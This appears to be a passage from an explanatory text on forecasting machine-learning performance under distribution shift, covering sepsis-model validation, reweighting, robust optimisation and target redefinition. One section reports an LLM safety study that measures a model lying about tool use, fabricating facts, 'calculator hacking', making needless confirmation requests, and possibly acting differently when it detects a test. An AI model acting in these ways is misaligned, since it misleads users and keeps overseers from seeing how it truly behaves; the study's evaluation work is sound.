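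Heyn and colleagues identified 17 challenges in six groups. Three groups relate to the choice of training data: a lack of guidelines for selecting it, an unclear design domain, and safety standards that do not suit machine learning. The other three concern run-time monitors, which often have to work with opaque models, unclear thresholds and little computing power.

Six interviewees said their requirements did not state how varied the data should be or when a dataset was complete. One recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Since nobody had written down the answers, teams selected data by habit.

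Teams can't settle these questions through effort alone, because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five types of road and four densities of traffic give 240 combinations. At 100 images each, a team needs 24,000 images, and adding five kinds of road surface raises that to 120,000. The team has to leave some combinations out. To choose sensibly, it must know which ones are common or dangerous where the car will drive, but it was hoping to learn that from the data.

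The operational design domain should help here, but three interviewees described it as uncertain, and Heyn and colleagues found that it depended on the available data. A team without pictures of snow may declare snow outside the domain. This is reasonable if the car will stay off snowy roads, but otherwise the car may meet snow that both the dataset and the specification leave out.

Five interviewees found little guidance in their companies' safety standards. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers acceptable rates of random hardware faults, but interviewees said it had no equivalent for software and did not address whether training data were representative. The study interviewed few people, and the companies' contact persons proposed the candidates, so the counts are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

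By 2026 some practitioners could define representative data more precisely. Gopinath and colleagues report that participants judged representativeness by whether the data covered the situations in which a system must behave safely. That criterion is more useful to a team than "varying weather", but the team still has to obtain the cases. The product owner with the missing crashes knew exactly which cases the dataset lacked and still didn't have them.

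### Models that another company trained

A team has to know something about both the training data and future users to call an input out-of-distribution. Teams that train their own model at least know something about the training data, but teams that adapt a foundation model (a large model that one organisation trains on broad data for many others to use) usually don't.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, offer a definition for this situation. Developers train such a model in stages. For a language model, these typically include pretraining on a huge body of text, fine-tuning on instructions with good answers, and further training on people's preferences between answers. A customer may add a stage with its own data. Each stage k has its own distribution, D⁽ᵏ⁾. An input x is OOD with respect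 to stage k if it is unlikely under D⁽ᵏ⁾ in some specified sense, for example if

p⁽ᵏ⁾(x) < τₖ

where p⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the probability of x under D⁽ᵏ⁾ and τₖ is a threshold that somebody has chosen. The input is OOD for the foundation model if it is OOD with respect to at least one stage that matters for the task.

The right remedy may depend on the stage at which the gap arose. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered the necessary programming knowledge, but the fine-tuning examples included nothing in that format. The model then fails to follow the instruction despite having the knowledge, so a team could try rewording the request before collecting more code.

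To apply the definition, a team needs data from each stage. Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part is available, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. They write that pretraining data are often only partially observable or unobservable, especially for proprietary models. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees had a similar problem with an ordinary supplier, who would not reveal all the details of a model.

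Suppose an insurer adapts a language model with 5,000 of its own claim letters, none of which concerns a flood. The insurer knows that flood claims are OOD with respect to its own adaptation data, but not whether the pretraining data included thousands of them. It may spend months collecting flood letters that the model does not need, or it may assume that such a large model was trained on every kind of claim and discover the gap only after the next flood. The insurer can test the model on flood claims it writes itself, though these may differ from real ones.

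The definition also leaves much to judgement. Almost any particular long text is improbable, so a simple probability threshold could mark ordinary letters as OOD. Somebody also has to decide which stages matter for the task. Full access to the pretraining data would not solve either problem, and nobody could read it all.

Wang and colleagues argue for systems that recognise an unfamiliar input and then choose a response, such as looking up a document, using a calculator or passing the case to a person. They support this mainly with reasoning rather than experiments. If they are right, such a system would handle unfamiliar inputs better, but its builders would still not know before release which ones would be common. The paper also describes many deployments as "open-ended", meaning that nobody can list or bound the possible shifts at design time. A team can still prepare for the most likely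 and most harmful shifts, as long as it remembers that its list is incomplete.

### How outside data changed the verdict on a sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model had been in use for some time before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis using public-health surveillance criteria, together with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

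Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on Epic's internal documentation and other vendor data. In Michigan it was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

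Part of the gap comes from the labels. Singh explained that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it began. The published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from this difference and how much from having different patients.

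A later study suggests that the definition of sepsis alone can considerably change a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. On the same patients, the model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. This spread of 0.09 can't be subtracted from the Michigan gap, because the model and definitions were different. But a hospital comparing its own result with a vendor's should first check that both used the same definition of sepsis.

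Michigan was also only one site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital at the upper end could have concluded that Epic's figures were accurate. In 2024, the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reported that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests.

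Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it with their own past records, which gives the model some data from the place where it will be used. In the 2026 study of 227,091 encounters at four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the model performed about as well as Epic had reported. Because all four systems had adjusted the model beforehand, the study can't show how it would have performed without local data.

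The four systems still differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of cases. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

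Dutta and colleagues were more cautious at Mass General Brigham. They trained the second version on about 250,000 local encounters, then ran it for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores. A silent test like this lets a hospital see how the model performs on its own new patients before anyone relies on it, and the alerts cannot affect what doctors do. However, the hospital can run the test only once it has the model, when the vendor has already made most of the design decisions.

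### Sending the model to the data

In the four-system study, each site analysed its own patients' data and the researchers pooled only the results. This approach, called federated evaluation, is the main remedy when owners cannot share their data. Each owner runs the model on its own data and returns only the scores.

MedPerf, a platform that Karargyris and colleagues describe, lets developers test medical models on hospitals' data without sending patient data to a central server. A committee first defines the clinical task, the labelling method and the performance measures. Each hospital then prepares its data with the committee's code, and developers package their models to run on the hospital's computers. The hospital runs each model, compares the answers with its labels and decides whether to upload the scores. In a competition to outline brain tumours in scans, organisers used MedPerf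 to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents, which gave them far more varied data than most developers could get by asking for copies of the scans.

Scores expose less about patients than their records do, but they are also less useful for finding out what went wrong. Suppose the model from the earlier example with groups A and B falls from 92.5% accuracy on its test set to 82.5% at a new site. The site may have equal numbers from both groups, or it may have the old 90/10 mix and an accuracy of only about 84% on group A instead of 95%. The developer could distinguish these explanations if the site reported accuracy by group, but someone has to think to request that beforehand. An engineer who had the images could look for a cause that nobody had thought of. Early users of MedPerf complained of limited information about the datasets and minimal error logs.

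There are still risks, because the developer has to give its model to outside organisations, which might copy it or try to reconstruct the training data from it. Karargyris and colleagues say technical safeguards should not replace legal obligations, although they hope standard terms will make agreements quicker to reach.

Federated evaluation also works only on data that somebody has already collected and labelled. Carmakers could test a model on one another's crash records, but none of them would have records of crashes severe enough to destroy the recorder. In medicine, each hospital has to extract and label its own cases, and smaller organisations often lack the staff for this. The scores will then come mostly from hospitals with enough staff to take part, and a developer may learn little about how the model would perform at the others.

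## How much does access to deployment data improve a forecast?

If the owner of the deployment data shares some of it, how much a team can forecast depends mainly on whether it gets only the inputs or the correct answers too. In the earlier example with two groups of customers, the model is right 95% of the time on group A and 70% of the time on group B. After release, the mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50 and accuracy on group A falls to 80%. The team has to estimate the resulting overall accuracy of 75% without knowing about either change.

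### No deployment data

A team with no deployment data can still work out a range for accuracy if it assumes that the model will do as well on each group as before. Accuracy will be 95% if every customer belongs to A, 70% if every customer belongs to B, and somewhere in between otherwise. This is enough for a team that needs only 65%, but most teams would want a narrower range, and to get one they have to use what they know about the customers. The earlier guess that B would make up 30% to 60% of customers gave a range of 80% to 87.5%.

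The true 75% is outside this narrower range, and is inside the wider one only by luck. If accuracy on group A had fallen to 50% instead of 80%, the overall figure would have been 60%, well below the supposed minimum. The old test results give no useful lower bound on accuracy if the relation between inputs and answers can change.

### Inputs without labels

Now suppose a pilot gives the team 2,000 customer records without outcomes. The team counts the groups, finds that they are equally common, and recalculates its old results for the new mix. Statisticians call the general method importance weighting. Each test case counts for more if cases like it are more common in deployment than in the test set, and for less if they are rarer. Write p(x) for how common an input is in the test set and q(x) for how common it is in deployment. The estimated loss in deployment is then

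R_Q(f) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ) ] L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The same formula works for accuracy. A case from group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a case from group B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracy is 82.5%.

The formula is valid under two conditions. The first, overlap, is that every kind of input in deployment also occurs in the test set. The earlier group C breaks this condition because it is missing from the test set. Software often rescales the weights to add up to 100%, so even if a fifth of the new customers belong to C, the team may get 82.5% again with no sign that the calculation leaves those customers out.

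The second condition is that the relation between input and answer stays the same. In the example it changes, so the estimate is 7.5 points too high, and more unlabelled records would not correct it.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the few test cases from group B now count for half of it. With 1,000 test cases, the margin of error grows from about ±1.6 points to about ±4.5. The pilot adds little uncertainty, because with 2,000 records the team knows group B's share to within about two points, which affects the accuracy estimate by only about half a point. The team would therefore gain more from labelling more group B cases than from collecting more unlabelled records.

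### Choosing what to reweight

Real inputs rarely fall into two groups. A customer record may have hundreds of columns, and no two photographs are identical, so a team can't count how common each input is. Programs can estimate the weights, but a change that has no effect on the model can make their estimates wrong. If every test record has a date from last year and every new record has a date from this year, a program that compares whole records will find no overlap, even if the date doesn't affect the model's output.

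*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by relying on users to identify what is likely to change. They write slicing functions, which are simple yes-or-no rules such as "the photograph is blurry" or "the comment mentions women". Mandoline compares how often each slice occurs in the old and new data, allows for rules that overlap or make mistakes, and reweights the old test results accordingly. Anything outside the slices, such as the date, has no effect on the weights.

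One test of Mandoline closely resembles the two-group example. A model classified faces as male or female, and the researchers arranged the data so that 1% of the old photographs and 30% of the new ones were blurry. One version of the model was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. With blurriness as the only slice, Mandoline's estimates of accuracy on the new photographs were off by 0.16 points on average. Using the accuracy on the old photographs as the estimate was off by 1.74 points, and the best method that reweighted on the image features was off by 0.53. When the task was to recognise toxic comments, however, that same method was off by 0.03 points and Mandoline by 0.12.

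In a harder test, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The old examples came from a single genre and the new ones from many. Across eight models, the score on the old examples differed from the score on the new ones by an average of 6.2 points and at most 15.6. Mandoline's estimate was off by an average of 3.6 points and at most 5.9. Here the slices were based on the models' predictions and how uncertain those predictions were, so nobody had to guess how the genres differed.

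Chen and colleagues also tried a dataset full of sentence pairs that share most of their words, though the second sentence often does not follow from the first. With a single slice for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. The researchers added slices for rough signs that the second sentence did not follow, for sentence structure and for the model's uncertainty, and the error fell to 5.9 points. Another slice, built from the program that compares features, reduced it to 0.6 points. Someone who thought only of shared words would have made a very poor forecast from the same unlabelled data. Even the best result needed some labels from the new dataset. The old dataset had so few of the difficult pairs that the researchers moved 1% of the new examples into it.

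### What labels add

To estimate the true figure of 75%, the team needs correct labels for a fairly small number of randomly chosen deployment cases. The margin of error is about 8.5 points either way with 100 labels and about four points with 400. But 100 labels may not be enough to reject the earlier reweighted estimate of 82.5%, since a result of 75% would be compatible with anything from about 66.5% to 83.5%.

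The team can learn more from the same 100 labels by separating the groups. About 50 will come from group A, where the model now scores 80%, give or take 11 points. That range is just narrow enough to rule out the old 95%. The team would know that something has changed among the customers it thought it understood best, and could label more of their data next.

### How often the relation changes

If the relation between inputs and labels rarely changed, unlabelled data would usually be enough. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this for tabular data (records in rows and columns). They used five datasets, three from the US census and two about traffic, to study seven settings with 169 pairs of training and deployment data. They then examined one shift from each setting closely. Six of these shifts were natural, and they constructed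 the seventh so that mainly the mix of inputs would change.

| Shift | What the model predicts | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
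| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger to older Californians (constructed) | Income of $50,000 or more | 11.2 | 0% |

Among pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, a changed relation was the main cause in 80% according to one passage of the paper and 87% according to another. Both figures exclude smaller falls, so neither shows how often the relation changes in general. Most of the pairs also compare places, and the one natural shift over time in the table came mainly from the mix. A company that will use its model in the same place a few years later may therefore have less to fear, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

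The figures also depend on how the researchers divided each fall between the mix and the relation. They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which compares the model's errors on the kinds of input that are common in both places. Any difference there must come from the relation, and the method attributes the rest to the mix. In the two-group example, accuracy falls by 17.5 points. Reweighting the old results first, as above, attributes 10 points to the mix and 7.5 to the relation. Cai and colleagues' method gives extra weight to group A, because it is common in both datasets, and attributes about 5.6 points to the mix and 11.9 to the relation. Both calculations are reasonable, but they give different main causes. The main cause of the two shifts near 60% in the table could plausibly change with the method too.

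Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation changes so often in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that matter. The data for the California income model had no column for how well people speak English, which presumably affects pay differently where most people speak Spanish. Adding this column from the census reduced the drop in accuracy in Puerto Rico from about ten points to about two. It made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota. A team would therefore need to know something about each destination to choose the right column.

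Photographs and text usually contain most of what a person needs to give the right answer, so Liu and colleagues expect the relation between inputs and correct answers to change less often in these kinds of data. If they are right, unlabelled data are more useful to a team with an image model than to one that predicts income or loan repayment. This may help explain Mandoline's good results, since Chen and colleagues tested it on images and text and assumed that the relation would not change.

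The choice of datasets also matters. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) introduced another collection of tabular datasets with distribution shifts. Critics have argued that its design favours tasks with stable relations for a model to learn, so a model's success there may not carry over to a place like Puerto Rico. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a later study of 7,650 shifts between places, addresses the same difficulty that training data may reveal little about the new place. It uses a language model to add background knowledge about each column, to try to make up for missing variables.

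### A promotion with no precedent

Both conditions for reweighting can fail together, as a case from an American online shop shows. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary in the journal *Information Systems Research*, describes a model that predicts churn, defined as a new customer not buying again within a year. The shop built the model in September 2013. Because the outcome takes a year to observe, the shop could train only on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. It then applied the model to people who first bought from October 2013 onwards.

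In October 2012 the shop had launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. Its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20%. A map of customers' characteristics showed limited overlap between those who came before and after the promotion. The relation between discounts and leaving also changed. Customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave before the promotion and less likely to leave after it. The model's AUC, the same ranking measure as for the sepsis models, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. A different type of model did about as badly.

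On these dates, when the shop built the model, it already had records of nearly a year's worth of customers from after the promotion. It could have compared them with the training data and seen that they were different. But the two groups overlapped too little for importance weighting to work, and the records could not fully show that the meaning of a large discount had reversed. The shop did know some of the outcomes, since anyone who had already bought again had not churned. The first complete outcomes for those customers would have arrived in October 2013, the month the shop started using the model. If it had waited a few months, it could have tested the model on a sample of them.

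However, the monthly results make the promotion a less certain explanation. A neural network tested in the commentary scored 0.733 on customers from September 2013, about as well as before the promotion, but only 0.631 on customers from October. If the promotion began a year earlier, something else may have changed that autumn, or one of the dates may be wrong.

### Planning for a bounded worst case

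A team that cannot get deployment data can choose a set of plausible changes and prepare for the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does this during training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. DRO looks for the settings θ that give the lowest loss under the worst distribution H in a chosen set 𝓗:

min over θ of [ max over H in 𝓗 of E_H( L(f_θ(X), Y) ) ]

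The set 𝓗, called the uncertainty set, contains the team's forecast. In the two-group example, suppose the team allows group B to make up as much as 60% of customers and accuracy on group A to fall as low as 80%. The existing model's worst-case accuracy is then 74%, slightly below the true 75%. If the team had allowed accuracy on group A to fall only to 90%, it would have calculated a worst case of 78%, which is too optimistic.

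Protection lowers accuracy when the mix stays the same, a loss the commentary compares to an insurance premium. If robust training produces a model that is right 88% of the time on group A and 80% on group B, it scores 87.2% at the 90/10 mix, 5.3 points less than the original. At 50/50 it scores 84% against the original's 82.5%, provided the relation stays the same. It does better than the original only if group B makes up more than about 41% of customers, so the team still needs some idea of the future mix to decide which model to use.

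The commentary reports two tests of its own version of DRO, which allows for changes in both the mix and the relation. On the shop's customers, its average AUC was 0.689, compared with 0.659 for ordinary training and 0.660 to 0.670 for six other methods. The second test used data on about 8,000 intensive-care patients from four regions of the United States. The model predicted deaths in a region it had not trained on, and its average AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.914. The commentary suggests that this improvement was larger because the hospitals differed mainly in their mix of patients.

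The method decides how large a change to allow for by leaving out one past period or region at a time and testing how well the model performs on it. The range of changes it allows for therefore comes from past data. A shop that has never offered more than 20% off has no earlier period that resembles "buy one, get two free". According to the commentary, a shift larger than the training data suggest may still harm the model.

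*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 revision of a paper by Liu and colleagues, found less benefit. Across 60,000 combinations of methods and settings, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the uncertainty set. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* gives one likely reason, which is that the worst case a robust method constructed from Californian data did not match the real states where the researchers tested it. Robust methods did improve when the researchers used data from the destination to choose their settings, but a team that needs DRO because it lacks deployment data can't do that. The commentary's better results are weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues' broader comparison because they come from one new method on two datasets.

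Teams can also test an existing model against invented changes. The commentary recommends altering the mix of customers, hiding some columns or changing the rule for the correct answer, and recording how the model's performance changes as the alteration grows. To measure the size of a change, a team trains a simple classifier to tell the old data from the altered data and notes its error rate, ε. The distance is

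d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance is zero if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and two if it is always right. When unlabelled deployment data arrive, the team can calculate the same distance for them and check whether it falls in the range where performance collapsed. However, a distance calculated from inputs alone would miss a change in how inputs relate to labels.

### Replaying old conversations to a new model

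A company replacing a model can test the new model on what people recently asked the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release.

The researchers chose user messages at random from recent conversations, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model, the grader, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or false claims about what a tool had found. The share of replies with each kind served as the forecast. After release, the same grader checked real replies in the same way.

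This task is easier than predicting churn in one respect. The grader applies the same definitions before and after release, so the correct label for a given reply should not change. However, what users write can change, and the live system may differ from the one tested.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones before looking at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but not made entirely in advance.

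Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. The researchers also compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where both were available and the change was this large, replaying conversations gave the right direction 12 times and the existing tests seven times.

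Replaying conversations had a harder time beating a simpler forecast, which assumes that the previous model's rates will continue. The researchers had predicted that replay would do better for GPT-5.4. It came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Its advantage appeared mainly when rates changed, and it came closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

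| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own later conversations to it. The users' messages were now the right ones, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Messages from a few months earlier were therefore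 a fairly good guide to what users would write next, at least for an established product and a new model similar to the old one.

The approach can also reveal a failure nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. The researchers treat this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

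Realistic messages are also harder to distinguish from real use, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. When the researchers asked a detector to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

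Replaying is harder when a model acts on files or websites, because these may have changed since the original session and an unreleased model could damage them. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code files, past responses and read-only network services, a model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Without that access, the judging model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

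Replaying old conversations can still miss some failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. The method generates only the next reply, so it can miss problems that develop as the user responds to the new model. It also depends on the grader to recognise misbehaviour. And if the new model can do things the old one could not, people may use it for tasks that are missing from the old conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would work after such an increase in capability.

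### Teams without past traffic

Outsiders and new companies don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to older models and agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. If a behaviour's true rate is 50 per 100,000, a forecast wrong by a factor of 1.75 would be about 29 or 88, and one wrong by a factor of 2.44 would be about 20 or 122. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a behaviour about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

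Old public data were therefore much better than no data, but the test was favourable because WildChat's messages came from users of earlier versions of ChatGPT and the forecasts were about later versions. A bank building its first chatbot would have to assume that its customers resemble people who tried a free general-purpose assistant. It could replay public conversations to look for harassment or invented facts, but those conversations probably contain few questions about the bank's own accounts and fees.

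A small team also has trouble collecting enough data to see rare failures. If it collects 1,000 conversations in a pilot, it has about a 30% chance of seeing even one case of a behaviour as common as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4. It would need about 8,500 to have a 95% chance. A pilot of 1,000 conversations can give a useful estimate of ordinary accuracy, but if it finds no serious failures, that is weak evidence that they are rare.

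Replaying helps least when the label depends on what people later do. An online shop can run a new churn model on old customers, but it will learn only whether those customers left under the old promotions. It needs outcomes under the new promotions, and even a few can help. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. The records helped more when they came from the kinds of worker for whom the relation between features and label had changed most, such as college-educated people in business and education. The researchers needed other labelled data from Puerto Rico to identify those workers, so a team without any would have to ask somebody who knew the place.

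A shop planning an unusual promotion could offer it to a few thousand customers first and count how many buy again within two months. That count is a poorer measure than churn over a year, but it might show early that large discounts had begun to bring people back.

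## What happens when the model's purpose or setting changes?

Some shifts come from the organisation that uses the model. The online shop chose to run the "buy one, get two free" promotion, so somebody there knew that discounts were about to change before any customer record showed it. That person may have worked in marketing and never thought about the churn model.

Four kinds of change tend to cause this trouble, and a team can foresee some of them much better than others.

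| Change | Invented example | What a team could know before release |
|---|---|---|
| The team redefines the target (the outcome the model predicts) during development | A team that should find unhappy customers predicts complaints, because it has complaints on file | Nearly everything, since the team makes the change itself |
| The model moves to new users or places | A hospital's model goes to rural clinics | That the move is coming and, after a visit, what the clinics are like |
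| The workflow or software around the model changes | A supplier replaces the clinics' cameras | Whatever somebody has planned and mentions to the team |
| The model's own decisions alter later data | Staff act on a warning and prevent the event | That this will happen and in which direction, but rarely by how much |

### Targets that depend on the available data

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, closely followed one change of target. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews there. They studied how business goals become prediction tasks, so their evidence about foreseeing shifts is indirect.

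A subsidiary, here called CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit or a short credit history. A manager wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them. After some debate, the business team decided that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

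The data scientists then found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. They settled on credit scores as a substitute, but CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. It could not get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. Ranges from different suppliers overlapped, which made them awkward to use as labels. Business analysts suggested, based on market research and word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the task became predicting who had a score above 500.

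The model failed even at this. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, and the model separated them at best slightly better than a coin flip would. Adding free tax data by postcode did not help. The team considered buying better data but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. The company halted the project two months later.

If the model had worked, the team would have tested it on credit scores, although the dealers cared about approvals. Suppose it correctly identifies 1,000 people with scores above 500, and dealers approve 700 of them, including 150 of the 300 with scores below 550. Lenders then raise their minimum score to 550, and approvals fall from 700 to 550. The model is still as accurate at identifying scores above 500, so a monitor that compares its predictions with credit scores would not detect the drop.

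CarCorp's team could not have known when lenders would become stricter, but it could have recorded that the target assumed a cut-off near 500 and asked a few dealers each year whether that was still true. It could also have asked whether the 10% of leads with known credit scores resembled the rest, since those scores came only from certain suppliers.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar improvisation in *Measurement as Bricolage*. They interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects and how they would choose one for an invented project. Participants weighed whether a target measured what they cared about against how predictable and simple it was, what resources it would require, and how easily it would transfer to other places. The last criterion, which the researchers call portability, comes closest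 to anticipating a change of setting. One participant, who worked with veterinary records, used coarse health information so that the model could run at different clinics.

Participants tended to be stricter about accuracy than about what the target measured. One wanted an AUC of at least 0.7 before going ahead with a project. Another switched from predicting heart problems in people with diabetes, which proved hard, to predicting kidney problems, which were closely related to the model's inputs. That participant accepted this weakness because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic. A third accepted an imperfect measure of reading ability for an online tutoring platform, but might have applied a different standard to university admissions.

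These compromises were reasonable for the first use. They become dangerous when somebody reuses the model knowing its accuracy but not the conditions under which its builders accepted the target. A university that found the reading model in a shared folder could easily make this mistake.

What a target measures can also change while its name stays the same. In the invented project, some participants considered using the length of a hospital stay to measure how sick a patient was. One pointed out that a patient might spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff. If the hospital hires more nurses, stays may become shorter even though patients are just as sick. This is called concept shift, and a manager who approved the hiring could predict it.

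In the study's clearest case of anticipation, a participant was building a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results accurately, but the participant realised that doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, whereas the model would screen everyone. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 tested patients have the disease, and the model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It flags 180 people, half of whom are ill. Among 1,000 ordinary visitors, only ten have the disease, and the model flags nine of them along with 99 healthy people. It may catch even fewer if mild cases look different from the ones doctors noticed. The participant's team could not find a workaround and abandoned the project.

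The test score gave no hint of this flaw. The participant found it by asking how patients had got into the dataset.

### An eye-screening model in Thai clinics

Google's work in Thailand between 2018 and 2020 shows what can happen when a model moves to a new setting with its own routines. The model looked for signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle,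 give a result in under ten minutes.

The team had considered the local population. Researchers from Thai hospitals and Google had already published *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), which concerned a nationwide screening programme. But comparing how well people and software grade photographs doesn't test whether somebody can take a usable photograph in the first place.

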